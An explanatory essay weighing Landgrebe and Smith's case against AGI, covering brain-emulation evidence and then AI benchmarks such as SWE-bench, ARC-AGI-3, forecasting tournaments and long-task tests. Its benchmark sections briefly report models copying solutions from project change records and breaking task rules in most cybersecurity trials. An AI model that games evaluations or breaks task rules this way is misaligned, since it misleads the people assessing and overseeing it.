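In another proposal for quantum processing in the brain, the physicist Matthew Fisher suggested that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which are much better isolated than ions or proteins, could stay entangled for seconds or longer inside small clusters of calcium and phosphate. If so, replacing ordinary calcium with a form whose nucleus is magnetic might change how the brain works. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which injections of the two forms were equally effective at reversing a deepening of anaesthesia in mice. Even if Fisher is right, the brain would be a quantum computer, which engineers could imitate with another quantum computer. Human abilities give little sign that the brain works this way. For example, quantum computers should be exceptionally good at factoring large numbers, which people do very badly.

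### Noisy parts and reliable behaviour

If the brain's physics is computable, the remaining question is how much of it a model must include. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could measure the state of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. But a brain's behavior can depend on that exact state only if its activity preserves tiny differences between states, and measurements of neurons suggest that noise soon obscures them.

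Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses, called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it may cause the release of a chemical that affects the next neuron, but often doesn't. At many synapses in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, release fails more often than it succeeds. If each of 1,000 synapses has a 30% chance of releasing its chemical, nobody can predict which ones will, but the number that do will almost always be between 250 and 350. A neuron can therefore respond reliably if it adds up their effects, but not if its response depends on exactly which synapses succeed.

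Cortical networks also amplify small disturbances. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated from recordings in anaesthetised rats that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. A single added spike would therefore soon change the exact pattern of activity completely. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because the exact pattern is too unstable to carry much information.

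Some neurons are more precise than this. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into cortical neurons. When the current was constant, spike timing varied between trials, but when it fluctuated as natural input does, many spikes recurred to within a millisecond. A good model might therefore need millisecond precision, which is still far coarser than the precision needed to track atoms.

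The strength of a synapse also seems to have limited precision. Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined pairs of synapses between the same two nerve fibres in a rat's hippocampus. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their size was probably noise. From these differences, the researchers estimated in 2015 that synapses have about 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.7 bits each. If all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain are similar, recording their sizes would take roughly 60 to 600 terabytes, plus space for the wiring diagram.

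Some heart operations provide more direct evidence. Surgeons cool the patient to around 18°C and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases. Most patients wake with their memories and abilities largely intact, although every molecule in the brain has moved in the meantime. The information that makes a person intelligent must therefore be stored in fairly stable structures, such as the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons.

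This evidence shows that an exact copy of the microscopic state is unnecessary, but not which larger details matter. Individual neurons may be more complicated than most models assume. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that reproducing the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron took an artificial neural network five to eight layers deep. A model that treats each neuron as a simple switch omits this complexity.

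### Models built from the fly's wiring diagram

Researchers can find out how much detail matters by comparing simplified brain models with real animals. The adult fruit fly is the best subject so far because its brain is small and neuroscientists have a nearly complete map of its connections, called a connectome.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this map to simulate more than 125,000 neurons joined by about 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule. Its voltage rises or falls with each incoming signal and gradually leaks back to its resting level, and the neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another depends only on the number of synapses between them and on whether the first neuron's chemical signal excites or inhibits the second.

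Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which other neurons fired. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, and the researchers confirmed this by switching those neurons on with light in living flies. The same model identified the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. By the researchers' count, about nine in ten of the predictions they could check were right.

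Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a different method to model the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome showed how 64 types of neuron connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how quickly each neuron responds. The researchers treated these as about 700 unknown numbers and used machine learning to adjust them until the network could detect motion in video. Although they didn't train the network on recordings of neural activity, the activity of its neurons agreed with the findings of 26 earlier experimental studies, including which types respond to light, which to darkness, and which to movement in a particular direction.

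A sceptic can point out that both models cover unusually favourable cases. Only a few synapses separate the neurons that taste sugar from those that extend the proboscis, and motion detection is a well-defined task that the same small circuit performs at every point in the fly's view. Shiu's model has no hormones, hunger or learning, although a hungry fly reacts to sugar differently from a well-fed one. Lappalainen and colleagues found that networks trained on the same wiring could detect motion in different ways, not all of which matched the fly.

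Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this last problem with artificial networks that they knew in full detail. A second network with the same connections could learn the same task and still have quite different activity. However, recordings from a fairly small number of neurons were often enough to correct the second network's activity in the other neurons. This suggests that a connectome alone often does not determine a brain's activity, but that the extra information needed may be modest.

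### The worm and the state of brain emulation

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does. Sceptics reasonably ask how anyone could emulate a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, if researchers still can't fully emulate the worm's nervous system.

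Part of the explanation is that the diagram doesn't show how the neurons affect one another. Many of the worm's neurons communicate through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on molecules that don't appear in the diagram. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the responses of the others. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to.

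These results suggest that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. The missing information is about particular chemicals, receptors and connection strengths, which biologists can measure. The results give no evidence that the behaviour depends on the exact state of the worm's atoms.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes considerable progress and large gaps. Worm models with simulated bodies now reproduce specific behaviours. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers can record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once. But they cannot record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, and they very rarely have both a connectome and activity recordings from the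 same individual. Simulations have approached the size of a human brain, but they use highly simplified neurons, so their size is a poor measure of how closely they resemble one.

Zanichelli and colleagues think it is still unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include hormones, the support cells called glia, and the rules by which synapses change. They suggest measuring as much as possible in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, then testing which details a model can leave out. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because little effort has gone into it.

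Their definition of emulation is stricter than AGI requires. An emulation has to produce the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. Not knowing the memory would be a serious failure for a copy of the writer, but general intelligence doesn't require knowing it, since another person who had read the diary wouldn't know it either.

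Machine-learning developers don't usually start from a connectome, so a failure to emulate the human brain would rule out only one way of building AGI.

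## How present AI systems perform on problems they have not seen

Landgrebe and Smith's theoretical argument, that nobody can model the complex systems behind intelligence, leads to a prediction that experiments can test. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on tests whose tasks are absent from their training data, continually renewed and hard for developers to optimise for. The reason they give is that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

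Taken literally, that reason is false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, far more than any collection of text contains. Most paragraphs that people type into a chatbot are new to it, and it usually handles them well enough. The version worth testing concerns new kinds of problem, which a system cannot solve by reusing or slightly changing an old answer.

A machine that passes a fair test refutes the claim that no machine can pass it. But no number of passes can prove that machines have no higher limit, and passing one test does not make a system an AGI. Failures are also inconclusive, because a later system may succeed. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. Their claim covers every machine anyone could build, so they say that flawed benchmarks weaken the evidence for AGI without showing that it is impossible.

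### Contaminated and broken tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Contamination occurs when the tasks or their answers get into a system's training data, which happens easily because developers train language models on much of the public internet. A contaminated system may do well by remembering answers instead of solving the tasks.

Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions and some commercial models could guess what they were. The models had probably seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith also cite, found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.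 Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

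Flaws like this one make scores too low, but OpenAI also found contamination, which makes them too high. Every leading model it tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification code.

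Landgrebe and Smith contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit contamination, though they acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. But leading models scored 23% when the benchmark came out in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

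The later scores are unreliable too. In the same audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

Some models also looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. When Cursor, a maker of programming tools, blocked access to these records and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to a company blog, Hyrax (2026). The lower score is still three times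 the launch figure, but nobody can say how much of the rise reflects better programming, because so many tasks are broken and the model may have memorized some solutions.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make remembered answers much less useful. The benchmark is a set of simple puzzle games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment what each move does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, uses a stronger definition of AGI than the usual one, under which a system must be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

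The score therefore depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it is

(human moves / AI moves)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needs 10 moves, a machine that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system can thus complete many levels and still get a low score.

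People solved all 135 of the benchmark's games. At the launch in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI system was 0.37%, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves) and 99.9% with a different one.

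#### Why the two harnesses gave different scores

The harnesses differ mainly in how much information the model retains. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

In July, OpenAI found that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on two settings in the official test harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester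 scored 48%.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the unpublished games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. With the same harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

There is a good case for the more generous harness, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every customer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. A tailored harness can produce high scores that don't carry over to other games. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and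 0% on an unfamiliar one.

#### Leaked answers or practice?

ARC Prize reports record scores only on unpublished tasks, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains as a precaution against contamination. The tasks could still leak when ARC Prize sends them to a company's servers. But Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 98.6% when it could remember what it had learned earlier in the game and 62.7% when it could not. The gap suggests that it had not memorised the solutions, because a system that had done so would hardly need that memory.

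Astra also appears to learn as it works. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it played a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding its way, added others for fighting and for dealing with moving patrols, and wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. It thus built a useful model of a small environment that nobody had described to it. ARC Prize also found that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

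Practice on similar games is a more plausible explanation than leaked answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with part of the gain coming from practice that did not help with other kinds of puzzle. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still.

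Landgrebe and Smith could reply that developers had begun to target ARC-AGI-3, whereas their prediction covers only tests that resist optimisation. That condition is reasonable if they say in advance which tests meet it. If they exclude every test that a machine passes, no result could contradict the prediction.

They could also point out that the games are much simpler than real life. ARC Prize agrees, and it calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and no randomness. Counting moves also doesn't capture every kind of efficiency. Astra's standard run cost about $26,000, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. The energy a player's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

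### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics offer better protection against contamination, because there are no answers to find on the internet. However, a problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had instead found published solutions that were missing from the website that tracks the problems.

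In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of open problems, AI solved 2 out of 68. That is only 3%, but mathematicians had not solved either problem before.

OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks that stay connected when any one link is removed. It states that every such network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because each edge belongs to two faces.

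In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, without independent review. The same model produced the result OpenAI had claimed a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Specialists have not yet confirmed that result. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so reviewers mainly need to check that the formal statement matches what the manuscript claims to prove. The others have no such proof, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could contain errors.

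Even a few confirmed proofs refute the idea that language models can only repeat answers from their training data. They are weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's main argument, which is more concerned with open, changing environments such as human societies. Mathematics, by contrast, has explicit rules, and a computer can recognise a correct proof, so a machine can try many approaches and discard the failures.

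### Predicting human affairs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that AI will ever predict much of social life. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises a working paper in which he argues that AI, like central planners, lacks the data it would need. Whether two people fall in love, for example, may depend on their childhoods and on the weather on a particular morning. The economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued in 1964 that nobody can predict what will happen next in a sufficiently complex system.

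His evidence includes a contest in which 160 research teams tried to predict how families' lives would turn out. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who organised it, published the results in 2020. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, from a child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and about 5% in whether the family had been evicted. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

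The contest is good evidence that survey data do not determine the course of a life. It is weaker evidence of limits on AI, because the models were trained on data from only about 2,000 families, and nobody showed that human judges could have done better with the same information.

Forecasting tournaments do compare machines with people. They also rule out contamination, provided that everyone answers before the event happens. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores each forecast by

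(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The best AI system, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These are roughly the scores of people who always give a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively, to what actually happens. AI had by then overtaken the general public, and developers have released much stronger models since.

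Results were similar in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Professional forecasters still clearly outperformed the best bots in the second quarter of 2025. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of most human entrants.

These results are consistent with Sunstein's view. He accepts that AI can sometimes forecast better than people and might give accurate probabilities even for complex systems, but he denies that more data will always push those probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The superforecasters' scores suggest that people cannot always reach that level of certainty either. Social unpredictability is therefore a reason to be cautious about using AI to plan an economy, but it does not put AI below the human level.

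Another reason politics is harder to predict than the weather is that governments react to one another's moves, as Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, observes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). Carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, but if one government expects an attack and prepares for it, the other may change its plans. This makes some forecasts unreliable however good the data are.

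Brenner also warns that systems trained on past events will miss unprecedented ones. His example is the Cuban missile crisis. Because the Soviet Union had never placed offensive missiles in a country like Cuba or done anything similar, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that it had not done so. The analysts were human, so this kind of mistake is not unique to machines. Brenner imagines AGI as more powerful than any human brain, but expects that it could still be surprised.

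### Long tasks and original research

Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, as evidence that their prediction is already coming true. One of its tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models that wrote out their reasoning solved the puzzle for short stacks but failed completely on taller ones, even when the researchers gave them the method.

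The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. Many people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake in a list that long. Alex Lawsen replied that models could write a correct program to print the moves for a tall stack, and that some of the paper's other puzzles had no solution. The experiment is better evidence that the models were unreliable over many steps than that they couldn't handle anything new. Much stronger models have since appeared.

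Unreliability over many steps still limits AI systems on tasks that resemble real jobs. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a benchmark of long tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of them. GPT-6 Astra, which had been almost perfect at ARC-AGI-3's games, completed 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law. The systems had up to eight hours for each task, and in finance they had to find the relevant information among thousands of files.

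Safety filters, which block risky requests, explain part of this. According to SemiAnalysis, the filters lowered the scores of both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra ranks first if the three affected fields are left out. Law was not one of those fields. The models also broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

Small errors may account for some of the gap between performance on short tasks and long ones, because they add up over many steps, as in Barak and Edelman's 100-step example. Competent employees also make mistakes, but they notice and correct many of them. If present systems are worse at this, that is a serious weakness, but not necessarily a permanent one. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also very low, so 12% is a poor guide to the upper limit, if there is one.

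Research is harder still to score, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers that researchers had written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering and produced a paper on each question, but the original researchers rejected both papers. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

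Two cases are too few to estimate how often such agents fail, and NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of the papers people submit. Still, the agents could run experiments, but their research did not satisfy the people who knew the questions best, which suggests that the agents lacked judgement more than programming skill. Giving the same questions to human researchers who had not seen the original papers, without telling the judges who wrote what, would show more clearly how far below human level the agents were.
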